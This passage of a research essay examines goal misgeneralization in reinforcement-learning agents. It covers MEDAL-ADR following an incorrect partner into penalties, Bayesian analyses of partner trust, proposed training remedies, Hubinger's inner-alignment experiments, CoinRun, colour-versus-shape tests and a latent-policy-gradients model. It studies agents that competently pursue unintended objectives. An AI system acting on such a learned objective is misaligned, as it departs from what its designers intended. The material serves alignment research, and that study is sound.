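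A partner that stops moving would test the description further. Suppose the expert walks the correct circuit for 900 steps and then stands still in an empty corner, in full view. If the agent's goal is to stay with its partner, it should go to the corner and wait. If it uses the partner only to learn where to go, it should continue the circuit from memory, as it does after the partner disappears. The agent would lose no points by waiting, but would miss rewards it knows how to collect.

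### Was it a sensible habit?

Bhoopchand and colleagues call the result "unsurprising", because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. On this view, the agent had learned that partners are reliable, which was true throughout its training, so following a partner into penalties would not mean it was defective.

Penalties in training may have strengthened the agent's habit of following its partner. When the partner was an expert, a penalty would usually have meant that the agent had strayed, for instance by touching the wrong sphere, and the right response was to get back behind the expert. If the agent responds the same way to penalties it receives while following an anti-expert, each one prompts it to keep following closely.

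A short calculation shows how far this explanation can go. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of partners that are anti-experts, and let $q$ be the chance of a penalty on any one visit behind a good partner. An anti-expert brings a penalty on every visit after the first. If mistakes behind a good partner are independent, the odds that the partner is bad after $k$ penalties in a row are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{k}$$

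Suppose that one partner in a thousand is bad and that one visit in ten behind a good partner ends in a penalty. After three penalties, the odds that the partner is bad are about even, and after five they are about 100 to 1. An agent with these expectations might reasonably follow the partner for a few visits, but not for twenty.

If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, however, the odds that the partner is an anti-expert stay at zero after any number of penalties. This was the case in training, where no partner was ever an anti-expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe this kind of training as building an approximation of the best possible inference into the network. But in a world without bad guides, an agent that makes the best possible inference would never conclude that a guide is bad. Trusting every guide was therefore sensible in training, but it left the agent no way to recover elsewhere.

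This explanation is compatible with describing the behaviour as an unintended goal, because the explanation concerns how training produced the policy, while the description summarises what the policy does in the test. They conflict only if the habit is a belief that the agent can revise in response to evidence during an episode.

Researchers could test this with the partly wrong circuits described above, by comparing how long the agent stays with partners whose laps contain three, two or no correct steps. An agent that judges its partner's reliability should leave the fully wrong partner soonest. An agent that stays equally long with every partner isn't using its penalties to judge them. That result would fit either a fixed goal of imitating or complete trust in partners, which would lead to the same behaviour in these tests.

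### Did the agent lack the ability?

The most serious challenge to the standard interpretation is that MEDAL-ADR couldn't solve the task alone, so it may not meet the capability condition for goal misgeneralization. If the agent couldn't find the order without a good guide, it might have failed when following an anti-expert because it lacked skill rather than because it had the wrong goal.

The weakest of the three replies is that the agent could have stood still. It didn't need to know the order to avoid the spheres, and it would have scored around 0 or 1 instead of a large negative number. Inability to explore therefore doesn't explain the size of the loss. But standing still isn't the intended goal, so this reply doesn't show that the agent met the capability condition.

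A better reply comes from the episode in which the partner switched to an incorrect route midway. By then, the agent had seen the correct circuit for 900 steps, and in the matching episode where the partner vanished, it continued that circuit unaided. The intended behaviour in this version of the test therefore required only memory, which MEDAL-ADR has, yet the agent followed the partner onto the wrong route. However, this reply relies on two plotted episodes. The agent may also be able to use its memory only when no partner is visible, since that was the only time it needed to do so in training.

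The last reply uses Shah and colleagues' test of capability, which is how quickly the agent could acquire the missing skill. The agent in the simpler GoalCycle3D setting moved on from following to experimentation, so MEDAL-ADR might do the same with a little more training. The preprint mentions fine-tuning towards experimentation as future work. This may not work in large fields with many obstacles, since the agent that learned to experiment trained in a small, empty one.

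The first step in settling this would be to repeat the midway switch across a hundred or more layouts, with the fully wrong circuit in the second half. If the agent regularly abandons a circuit it can complete alone, lack of ability can't be the explanation.

Another option is to test an agent that already passes solo trials. There are two good candidates: the GoalCycle3D agent that reached the experimentation phase, and the GoalCycle agent that Ndousse and colleagues retrained with experts in a quarter of its episodes. If either one followed an anti-expert into repeated penalties, its behaviour would meet the capability condition without any argument about tuning. If both broke away, that would suggest that MEDAL-ADR followed partly because it had nothing better to do. (The GoalCycle agent could also see its partner's success colour, so the researcher would have to keep that colour fixed.)

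### Evidence from inside the network

The GoalCycle3D team collected 200 episodes of play for a classifier that used memory units to detect the expert's presence. The team called a unit a *social neuron* if the classifier gave it a weight above 0.05. These few units carried more than 90% of the total weight.

The team then replaced the social units' values with random numbers drawn to resemble their normal activity. In a separate version, it kept the social units' values and replaced all the others. The classifier depended on the social units and could reliably predict the expert's presence from them alone.

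These changes, which the team calls causal interventions, affected only the classifier's inputs. The agent had already finished its episodes, so its behaviour could not change. The experiment therefore shows where the network stores the fact that a partner is present, but not that this information makes the agent follow.

To test that, researchers would have to change the units while the agent is playing. They could let the expert demonstrate a correct circuit, turn it into an anti-expert, and then hold the social units at their "no partner" values. If the agent returned to the correct circuit, the units would be part of the reason a visible partner overrides the agent's memory. If it kept following the partner, the network must be using other information about the partner, perhaps directly from the LIDAR.

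The *goal neuron* is a single unit that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere, whether or not the visit earns a reward. In one episode, the agent entered the same sphere twice and earned a point only the first time, but the unit became active both times. Its activity stays high while the agent is inside, dips slightly just before the agent leaves and then drops sharply. The team found the unit by looking for units whose activity varied strongly over an episode.

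A penalty or a repeat visit weakens the unit's response when the agent is alone, but penalties did not weaken it beside a noisy partner. The team suggests that the unit signals an expected reward. If so, the partner's presence may keep that expectation high even when visits lead to penalties.

This would fit an agent that has learned to discount penalties near a partner. The network is also less likely to be ignoring its reward input altogether, because penalties seem to affect the unit when no partner is there. But the evidence is a few plots of one unit, and the team did not change that unit to see whether the agent's choices changed. Recordings of the goal neuron while the agent follows a full anti-expert would be more informative. If the neuron's response shrank with each penalty but the agent kept following, that would mean the losses affected the network's internal activity without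 changing the agent's behavior.

### Changing the reward that the agent sees

The tests above change the partner and leave the agent's reward input accurate, but a researcher can also do the reverse. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposes training an agent that receives its previous reward as part of its observation, then altering that input at test time. The researcher measures whether the agent keeps pursuing the original reward or switches to the one it is shown. Hubinger suggests comparing this agent with one that never receives the reward as an input and another that sees in advance what reward each possible action would bring.

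The experiment tests where the agent's goal is stored. If training has written the goal into the network, the agent should either keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both rewards. If the network instead treats the displayed reward as a pointer to its goal, the agent should do well on the new reward and badly on the old one. Hubinger also recommends giving the agent a memory to track rewards over several steps, and suggests adding noise to the displayed reward as an extension.

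MEDAL-ADR already has the two features this experiment needs, a memory and a reward input. But the sphere game changes what the experiment can measure, because the order changes with every episode and an agent can learn it only from its partner or from the rewards it sees. Altering the displayed reward therefore makes these two sources conflict.

A full version would test two kinds of partner, each with accurate and false displays. The real rewards would stay the same in every case, and only the number entering the network would change.

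| Partner's route | Reward the agent sees | Copier | Agent that relies on the displayed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | Follows | Follows |
| Correct | A penalty at every visit after the first | Follows | Leaves a good partner |
| Fully wrong | Accurate | Follows | Leaves a bad partner |
| Fully wrong | A point at every visit | Follows | Follows |

The two rows with a fully wrong partner would be especially useful for MEDAL-ADR, because comparing them doesn't require the agent to find the order itself. The partner takes the same route in both, and only the displayed reward differs. If the agent also moves the same way in both, its reward input has no effect on how it follows. If it hesitates, falls behind or avoids some spheres when it sees penalties, it does respond to them, and its problem is finding a better alternative.

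Shah and colleagues used a similar control on the video game in which the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, which suggested that it had been picking up coins by accident on its way to the end. Hiding or altering the reward input while MEDAL-ADR has a partner would likewise show whether it uses that input.

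Hubinger's comparison agent without a reward input would also be a useful baseline. If it were trained in GoalCycle3D with the same experts, it would have no direct signal that a visit had gone wrong, so its best policy would be to follow them. If MEDAL-ADR lost as many points as this agent when following an anti-expert, its access to the penalties would not have protected it.

False displays might also disrupt MEDAL-ADR's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its goal, because in training it would rarely have seen a long run of penalties beside an expert. The researcher should therefore start with one false penalty per episode, which resembles an ordinary mistake, then increase the number gradually and check that the agent still avoids obstacles and moves normally. If it leaves its partner only when its movement also breaks down, the false penalties have probably confused it rather than changed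 where it is trying to go.

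## Training agents to copy only when copying pays

Retraining should produce an agent that follows its partner at first, counts each penalty as evidence against that partner, and, once that evidence is strong enough, leaves to work out the order itself. In Shah and colleagues' illustration of the intended behaviour, the agent follows an anti-expert to a yellow and then a purple sphere, loses a point at the purple one, and starts to explore after that single penalty. Whether one penalty should be enough depends on how common bad partners are, which an agent can estimate only from its training.

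### How many penalties should it take?

Suppose that 95% of the partners in training are experts. An expert leads the agent into a penalty on 2% of visits, and a bad partner does so on 80%. (The first visit always earns a point, so it doesn't count as evidence.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is an expert after one penalty is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.02}{0.95\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.80}=\frac{0.019}{0.059}\approx 0.32$$

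and after two penalties in a row it is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.02^2}{0.95\times 0.02^2+0.05\times 0.80^2}=\frac{0.00038}{0.03238}\approx 0.012$$

Each penalty divides the odds that the partner is an expert by 40, so trust falls from 95% to 32% after the first penalty and to about 1% after the second. These figures depend heavily on the starting mix.

| Experts among training partners | After one penalty | After two | After three |
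|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 32% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 38% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To turn these beliefs into a decision, the agent has to compare following with its alternative. A visit behind an expert earns 0.96 points on average, and a visit behind a bad partner loses 0.6. If $p$ is the probability that the partner is an expert, the next visit behind it earns on average

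$$0.96\,p-0.6\,(1-p)=1.56\,p-0.6$$

This is positive when $p$ is above about 0.38. An agent that can't find the order alone should follow while $p$ is above that value and otherwise stay off the spheres. With 95% experts, it should stop following after one penalty, as in the illustration. With 99.9%, it should keep following after the first penalty, and a second brings $p$ almost exactly to the break-even value. An agent that can find the order alone should stop following sooner, because it has a better alternative than staying off the spheres.

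Each correct visit multiplies the odds that the partner is good by 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, so two or three of them cancel out a penalty. A partner that starts well is therefore hard to abandon. If 95% of partners are experts and this one has made ten correct visits, it takes six penalties in a row before the partner is more likely bad than good. This calculation assumes that partners never change. If some training partners turned bad midway, the agent would have reason to give old evidence less weight and leave earlier.

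The agent's own mistakes also matter, because it sees only its own penalties. If it sometimes touches a wrong sphere, so that 12% of its visits while following an expert end in a penalty, its trust falls only to 74% after one penalty and 30% after two.

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour gets the most reward across the training mix. These calculations show what that behaviour would look like, though a trained network need not carry out any of them.

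### Which remedies researchers have tested

Researchers have suggested several changes to training. Only some have been tried in environments with hidden orders.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Experts that make mistakes | Tested by Cook and colleagues in two sequence games |
| Partners with aims of their own | Proposed for MEDAL-ADR in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* |
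| A mix of solo and partnered episodes | Tested by Ndousse and colleagues in GoalCycle, in one run |
| Several hypotheses, with caution where they disagree | Proposed by Shah and colleagues |

### Partners of mixed quality

Cook and colleagues sometimes gave their expert false information about the sequence, so it made purposeful mistakes, such as heading for the wrong goal, instead of moving erratically. They wanted the agent to learn that other players can be wrong.

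Cook and colleagues compared experts with different levels of accuracy in a game called Memory Sequence, in which the agent has to predict a hidden string of up to 24 digits. A correct prediction earns a point, and a wrong one loses a point and ends the trial. After training, each new agent learned from earlier agents instead of the expert. Agents did worse in this test if their training expert had been too accurate, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance on others. If the expert had been too random, the agents never learned to make use of other players. In the grid game described earlier, where the agent has to find an expert and follow it, the best expert accuracy was higher but still not perfect.

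These results support the idea that agents learn little independence from a flawless expert, but they don't show that the agents would stop following an anti-expert. In the grid game, the researchers always chose the best agent of the previous generation as the new partner. In Memory Sequence, the learner saw the whole previous generation, but the researchers had sorted it by performance, so an agent's place in the list showed how far to trust it.

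Mistakes by good partners can even make an agent slower to leave a bad one. If experts in the example above erred on 20% of visits instead of 2%, each penalty would divide the odds by only 4. Trust would still be 83% after one penalty and 54% after two. Training also has to include partners that are persistently wrong, which is why the preprint's proposal covers experts with different objectives as well as noisy ones. The hypothesis is that the agent would then learn which partners to learn from and when to explore alone.

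If too many partners are bad, training would probably teach a beginner to avoid the spheres before it had learned anything useful. With the numbers above, a beginner that can only follow needs more than 38% of its partners to be experts to gain from following. A designer could start with experts alone and add bad partners once the agent follows reliably.

MEDAL-ADR's training method would need a correction first, because it uses the cultural transmission score (CT) to decide when to make tasks harder. CT divides by the partner's score, which is negative for an anti-expert. Suppose an anti-expert finishes on −21. A copier might score −21 with it present throughout, −10.5 with it present for half the episode, and 0 alone. Its CT would be

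$$\frac{\tfrac12(-21-10.5)-0}{-21}=0.75$$

which is the same as for a pure follower of a perfect expert. The training system would treat following a partner into penalties as a success. Computing CT only from episodes with experts avoids this.

The training mix should also include partners whose circuits have two or three correct steps per lap. With five spheres, there are ten possible pairs of neighbours. The rewarded circuit uses five of them and the fully wrong circuit uses the other five, so an agent that knows its partner is a full anti-expert can work out the correct order from the wrong one without exploring. If training included only experts and full anti-experts, the agent could learn to copy until the first penalty and then switch to the opposite circuit. It would look like a rule learner but would fail with a partner that was wrong in only some of its steps. The partners should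 all move in the same way, or the agent could learn to recognise the bad ones by how they walk.

### Episodes with and without a partner

An agent that trains alone part of the time can learn to do a task without following an expert. The GoalCycle agent that Ndousse and colleagues retrained with experts in only a quarter of its episodes could still find the order of the tiles when tested alone. With experts present, it did about as well as the version that always trained with them, both with three tiles and in a four-tile game it had never trained on. This result comes from one run at one ratio, and Ndousse and colleagues say they did not thoroughly explore other ways of combining solo episodes with expert ones.

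Cook and colleagues also removed the partner gradually, lowering the chance of seeing it from 1 to 0 over an entire training run. Each finished agent became the partner for the next. In Memory Sequence, agents that had learned from one earlier generation outperformed an agent trained alone for the length of five generations. The hidden sequence stayed the same throughout, so the agents stored one answer in their weights. The result shows that a partner can help an agent learn a skill that it keeps, but not that the agent could find a new rule.

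Solo practice raises the value of leaving a partner but gives an agent no reason to doubt one. An agent that earns almost a point per visit alone loses very little by leaving a good partner, so even weak evidence that its partner is bad should be enough to make it leave. In the GoalCycle run, however, every partner was an expert, which corresponds to the bottom row of the trust table. An agent probably needs bad partners as well as solo episodes, to give it a reason to doubt.

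### Keeping more than one hypothesis

Shah and colleagues suggest representing all the policies that fit the training record, instead of just one. A simple way to approximate this is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The system acts when the networks' choices agree and defers to a human when they don't. In the sphere game, a copier and a rule learner would agree while following an expert, but disagree soon after an anti-expert's first mistake. If no human is available, the system could stop entering spheres at that point, which would cap its losses.

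Shah and colleagues point out that a system that requires unanimous agreement may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages over hypotheses depends heavily on the probability it assigns to each one at the start. A more basic problem for this test is that an ensemble helps only if it contains a rule learner. Ten networks trained beside the same perfect expert might all learn to copy, and they would then agree on copying even when it led to penalties.

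A hand-written rule can guarantee that the alternatives are there. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, tested one on *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The learner sees what other players choose but not what they earn. From its own rewards, it works out the probability $\pi_{\text{own}}(a)$ that each option $a$ is the best. It also estimates how often player $i$ chooses each option, written $\hat\pi_i(a)$. The method amounts to giving each player the score

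$$Z_i=\sum_a \pi_{\text{own}}(a)\,\hat\pi_i(a)^{1/c}$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The learner scores itself in the same way. If another player has the highest score, the learner acts on a blend of that player's choices and its own beliefs. Otherwise it relies on its own beliefs.

The formula scores a player that always picks the same option by the learner's probability that this option is the best. With ten options and no experience, that is 0.1. A player that chooses at random scores less than 0.1, and so does the learner itself before it has any experience, so the learner starts by copying the consistent player. If the copied option gives low rewards, the learner's probability that it is the best falls towards zero, the player's score falls with it, and the copying stops. This achieves the target behaviour from the start of the section without any assumption about the share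 of bad partners.

Mirzaei and colleagues ran most of their tests over 2,000 choices among ten options, the best of which gave a reward 90% of the time. When the only other player chose at random or always picked the worst option, a learner using the new method soon fell back on its own experience and did about as well as a solo learner. A rival method based on more optimistic assumptions about other players did badly in these cases. Beside a perfect player, however, the new method's caution tended to make it do worse than the rival, although adjusting its settings could close the gap.

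In another test, one player went from perfect to random over 1,000 choices, while a second player did the reverse. The scores tracked the change. MEDAL-ADR failed a similar test when its partner switched to a wrong route midway. But a bandit task has no obstacles, no sequence to remember and no partner to keep in sight. The researchers also wrote the trust rule, whereas a GoalCycle3D agent would have to learn one in training.

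### Learning from a partner with different goals

A partner can be useful even if it wants something else. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, built a learner that uses another player, the mentor, only as a source of information about where moves lead. It judges for itself whether those places are worth reaching. It estimates the long-run value $V$ of each state $s$ as

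$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max\left\{\max_a\sum_t P(t\mid s,a)\,V(t),\ \sum_t P_m(t\mid s)\,V(t)\right\}$$

$R$ is the learner's own reward function. $P(t\mid s,a)$ is its estimate of the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $t$, and $P_m(t\mid s)$ is how often it has seen the mentor go from $s$ to $t$. The mentor's rewards don't appear in the formula. If the mentor's moves lead to states that have little value to the learner, the second term is small and the learner ignores that term.

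In one experiment, a maze had a dangerous shortcut where a wrong step sent the learner back to the start. Learners first found a safe but long route. The mentor had a different start and goal, and its route used the shortcut. A learner that watched the mentor eventually took the shortcut too and almost doubled how often it reached its own goal.

The learner also accounts for how much evidence it has by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from both estimates, and it uses the mentor's only if that is still at least as high as its own. Price and Boutilier tested this check with a trap, in which high rewards lay behind obstacles and the learner's initial assumptions wrongly implied that the mentor could reach them. The learner consistently got stuck near the rewards without the check. Adding it consistently let the learner escape and do only slightly worse than one that had no mentor.

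This learner would not share MEDAL-ADR's fault, but it knows the reward of every state before visiting it, an advantage that the sphere game removes. An agent facing unmarked spheres can't judge a partner's destination this way until it has found part of the order. After that, it could use even an anti-expert's path to find a way around obstacles while choosing its own spheres.

How an agent copies also affects whether it can stop copying. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* compares simulated learners that are biased towards an expert's moves with learners that raise their estimate of an action's value when they see the expert take it. The second type reached the expert's level in training. A penalty can lower that estimate again, but it can't lower a fixed bias towards the expert. The expert in these simulations was competent, however, so they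 don't test whether the second type would stop copying a bad one.

### When copying pays, and whom people copy

The best-known comparison of copying strategies is a tournament based on a bandit problem, which Rendell, Boyd and colleagues reported in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). Mirzaei and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that social learning is effective. They also note that, unlike in their own setting, a player who observed someone else's behaviour in the tournament also received a noisy reading of the reward it earned. This makes copying much safer, because the observer can reject a bad choice without trying it. GoalCycle's success colouring provides similar information, but GoalCycle3D does not, so the tournament is weak evidence about how much a GoalCycle3D agent should copy.

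People can choose whom to copy without seeing rewards. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) asked 150 adults to collect coloured gems in a small online grid. The participants knew the values of three gems and watched two simulated players choose among them. Only one player valued the gems as they did. In the next levels, participants could see which way each player went but not where the gems were, and 63 out of 72 followed the player who shared their values.

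In the first level that contained only new gems of unknown value, 50 of the 72 participants copied the player who had previously shared their values, and in the second, 55 did. The participants who copied had already checked that player on gems whose values they knew.

A separate group of 78 had to make a longer inference. They saw two new players make choices that matched those of the original two, then decided which new player to copy. In the first level, 52 chose the one likely to share their values, but in the second only 41 did, which is close to chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. About a third of all participants mentioned choosing at random, and they scored lower, so the figures may understate what attentive people can do.

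This suggests a training design for the sphere game. An episode could begin with a short period when the agent already knows the order, while a partner visits the spheres in either that order or a wrong one. The order would then change, and the agent would have to decide whether to follow the same partner. The agent could use the first period to identify a bad guide before losing any points.

Copying can also help people who have little need to copy. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants saw both shared data and one another's opinions. An ideal reasoner in that position would not imitate, but participants did, and they performed better as a result. The paper notes that if everyone ignored the data and copied everyone else, the group would do very badly. It proposes adding players whose actions don't depend on the data, which would be a human version of training with bad partners.

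### Partners that nobody thought to include

The main objection to varied training is that designers can't foresee every way a partner may be wrong. Shah and colleagues call this a core difficulty and note that designers often miss the relevant variety even in image classification, a relatively simple task.

More varied training worked in two games, but in both cases the researchers already knew which situation was missing. One was CoinRun, the video game with the misplaced coin. In the other, the game with apples, shields and monsters, longer training episodes stopped agents from collecting shields they didn't need. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps, because they had experienced a world without monsters.

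A partner in the sphere game could walk the wrong order from the start, switch to a wrong order after ten correct laps, or be right about four spheres and wrong about the fifth. It could also follow a different order that earns rewards for it but not for the agent. Following any of these partners brings more penalties than following an expert. If training includes enough kinds of bad partner, the agent may do better with a general habit of checking its own rewards than with a separate response to each kind. It could then also handle the kinds that a designer will probably leave out.

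To test whether training produces that habit, a researcher could train an agent with experts and with partners that get none or three of the five steps right. The researcher could then pair it with two kinds of partner left out of training, those that get two steps right and those that go wrong midway, and compare how many points it loses before leaving with the losses of an agent trained only with experts. If the losses are small with familiar kinds of partner but large with the new ones, the agent has memorized the kinds it trained with instead of learning the general habit.

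Even a general habit would work only if penalties arrived early and did little damage. If a partner's first mistake were irreversible, or were penalised only after the episode, an agent that waited for a penalty would learn too late. Varied training could still help, but only by teaching the agent to recognise an unreliable partner from something other than its own losses.

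## Tests with objects that can be told apart

In the experiments so far, the cue that competed with the hidden rule was a partner, but objects can also carry competing cues. In training, the designer gives the rewarded object several visible features that always occur together, such as a colour, a shape and a place in the level. In the test, the designer splits these features across different objects, and the agent's choice shows which feature it relies on.

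### When to use distinct objects

GoalCycle's tiles look identical, so an agent has to find out in every episode which tile gives the next reward. When objects look different and their appearance predicts the reward, the agent can learn which one to choose during training and store this in its weights. It then needs neither a memory nor a partner, and a test episode can end as soon as it touches an object. Training therefore takes little enough compute to train hundreds of agents, and the test measures how often each agent chose one object over the other.

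The weakness of this design is that the test may have no right choice. Suppose an agent has trained on a yellow line and must then choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in its training favours either one, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. By contrast, an agent that follows an anti-expert loses points and can detect the loss.

Researchers can therefore use distinct objects to test which feature an agent has learned to associate with the reward, and identical objects to test whether the agent changes its behaviour when the rewards contradict that behaviour.

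### The proposal and its caveat

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* outlines such tests under the heading "Objective unidentifiability". Hubinger proposed training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives lead to different behavior. The aim is to find an agent that competently pursues one of these objectives while earning little of the true reward. Hubinger also suggested changing the network's size and built-in biases to see whether the agent then learns a different objective.

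Hubinger soon cautioned that if a designer makes two objectives earn exactly the same reward in training, it is unsurprising that the agent learns the unintended one. Hubinger thought a demonstration would be more convincing in an environment where the overlap arises naturally, and guessed that networks would tend to learn objectives that are easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of their input.

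Rohin Shah, later the first author of the goal misgeneralization paper, was less interested in which objectives networks tend to learn. Shah argued that ordinary training would almost inevitably produce a wrong objective because so many are possible, and that knowing which one wouldn't help much. That objection is somewhat weaker if these tendencies follow a pattern that researchers can predict.

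### The coin and the end of the level

In the best-known early test, already described, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, and their agents mostly ran past it to the right-hand end of the level. The coin, worth 10 points, still had some influence on the agents, since they missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

"The right-hand end" combines two cues, a wall and a direction, so the researchers separated them by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued rightward through it every time. Yet the network's forecast of future reward was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and the forecast depended on different cues, although both had been learned from the same rewards, and a test that only moved the coin would not have revealed this difference.

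Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Randomizing 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing more reduced it further. With 2% randomized, an agent that never touched the coin in those levels would lose an average of at most 0.2 points out of 10 per episode, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned.

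A similar repair worked less well in a maze game. Agents trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner in the test, wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that headed for the corner still ended up near the cheese, so the habit did little harm. In CoinRun, by contrast, a randomly placed coin could be anywhere in the level. A few training episodes in which the misleading cue fails badly may therefore correct such a habit better than many in which it is slightly off.

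Another of their games partly addresses Hubinger's caution, because its two objectives were never equivalent. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

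### Colour against shape

None of these tests compares two visible features of the same object. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post from the same project by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), describes the first version of a test that does. An agent learned to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. In the version that Langosco and colleagues published, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

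Both versions suggest that colour guides agents more than shape does. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the comparison was uneven. The game shrinks each picture before the network receives it. This made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed dead ends. Training an agent then took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

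The 100 agents trained on the yellow line differed only in their random seed. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels. With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. With a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, so changing the seed alone could change whether an agent appeared to prefer colour or shape.

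The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either of those two channels. On a black background, the test objects then look like this:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Same as the training line | Invisible | Visible, different shape |
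| Green | Invisible | Same as the training line | Visible, different shape |

An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the yellow gem over the red line, which looks like a preference for colour. It should also choose the green line over the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. Both choices would result from its reliance on the green channel, not from a general preference for colour or shape.

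Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 more agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' choices between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The channel therefore explains much of this variation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

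Some outcomes were much rarer. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who had trained just that agent would have drawn a conclusion that none of the other 511 supported.

### Predicting preferences from training

These early experiments show that an agent can learn to pursue an unintended feature, but they don't show how to predict which one. Brown and Young studied that question in May 2026, using many more training histories and a model of how each history shapes an agent's preferences.

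Brown and Young's agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then trained eight copies of each agent for a second stage, each copy on a different red or black object, which added 96 two-stage agents for a total of 108. Another 190 agents had a second object that gave no reward in view during at least part of their training.

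The researchers tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, including some in a colour and shapes never used for a goal. For each of the 276 pairs, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. One score per object summarises most of these choices. The average score of all objects that share a feature shows how much the agent values that feature.

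Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of the early maze result. Agents were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to black, the colour of the maze walls. But the relative influence of shape and colour depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

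The first stage of training had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much it came to value the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

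### How latent policy gradients work

The model Brown and Young call *latent policy gradients* replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It simulates how training would change those numbers. Let $\phi$ be a list of ten zeros and ones that marks an object's colour and shape, and let $w$ be the ten numbers. The object's value is

$$v=\phi\cdot S w$$

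where $S$ is a table that sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. The probability that the agent reaches object $A$ first when $B$ is also present is

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1}$$

and the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

A simulated training stage raises the probability $p$ of reaching the goal. Since real agents don't become perfect, the model also gives a bonus for some randomness, so it maximises $p+\tau h(p)$, where $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. With no second object in view, this stops raising the goal's value once it reaches $1/\tau$. The full effect of the stage is

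$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}\;S^{\top}\phi$$

The important part is the numerator, the gap between the target value and the goal's current value. If earlier training has nearly closed this gap, the new stage changes little.

Psychologists know this pattern from the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. In that model, an animal learns about a signal in proportion to the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. If a light already predicts food, the animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, an effect called *blocking*.

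A small example shows the same effect in the maze. Suppose every feature learns at the same rate with no spillover, all values start at zero, and the target $1/\tau$ is 2. Training on a red cross alone then gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 1, so the red cross is already worth 1, which leaves only 1 more for red and cross to share.

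| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, old values persist. In the middle two, the value of the shared feature grows, the value of the new one lags behind, and the order of training matters. The agent in the second row trained most recently on a cross, but if it were offered a diamond and a cross, both in a colour to which it assigns no value, it would still choose the diamond in about 62% of the episodes in which it reached either.

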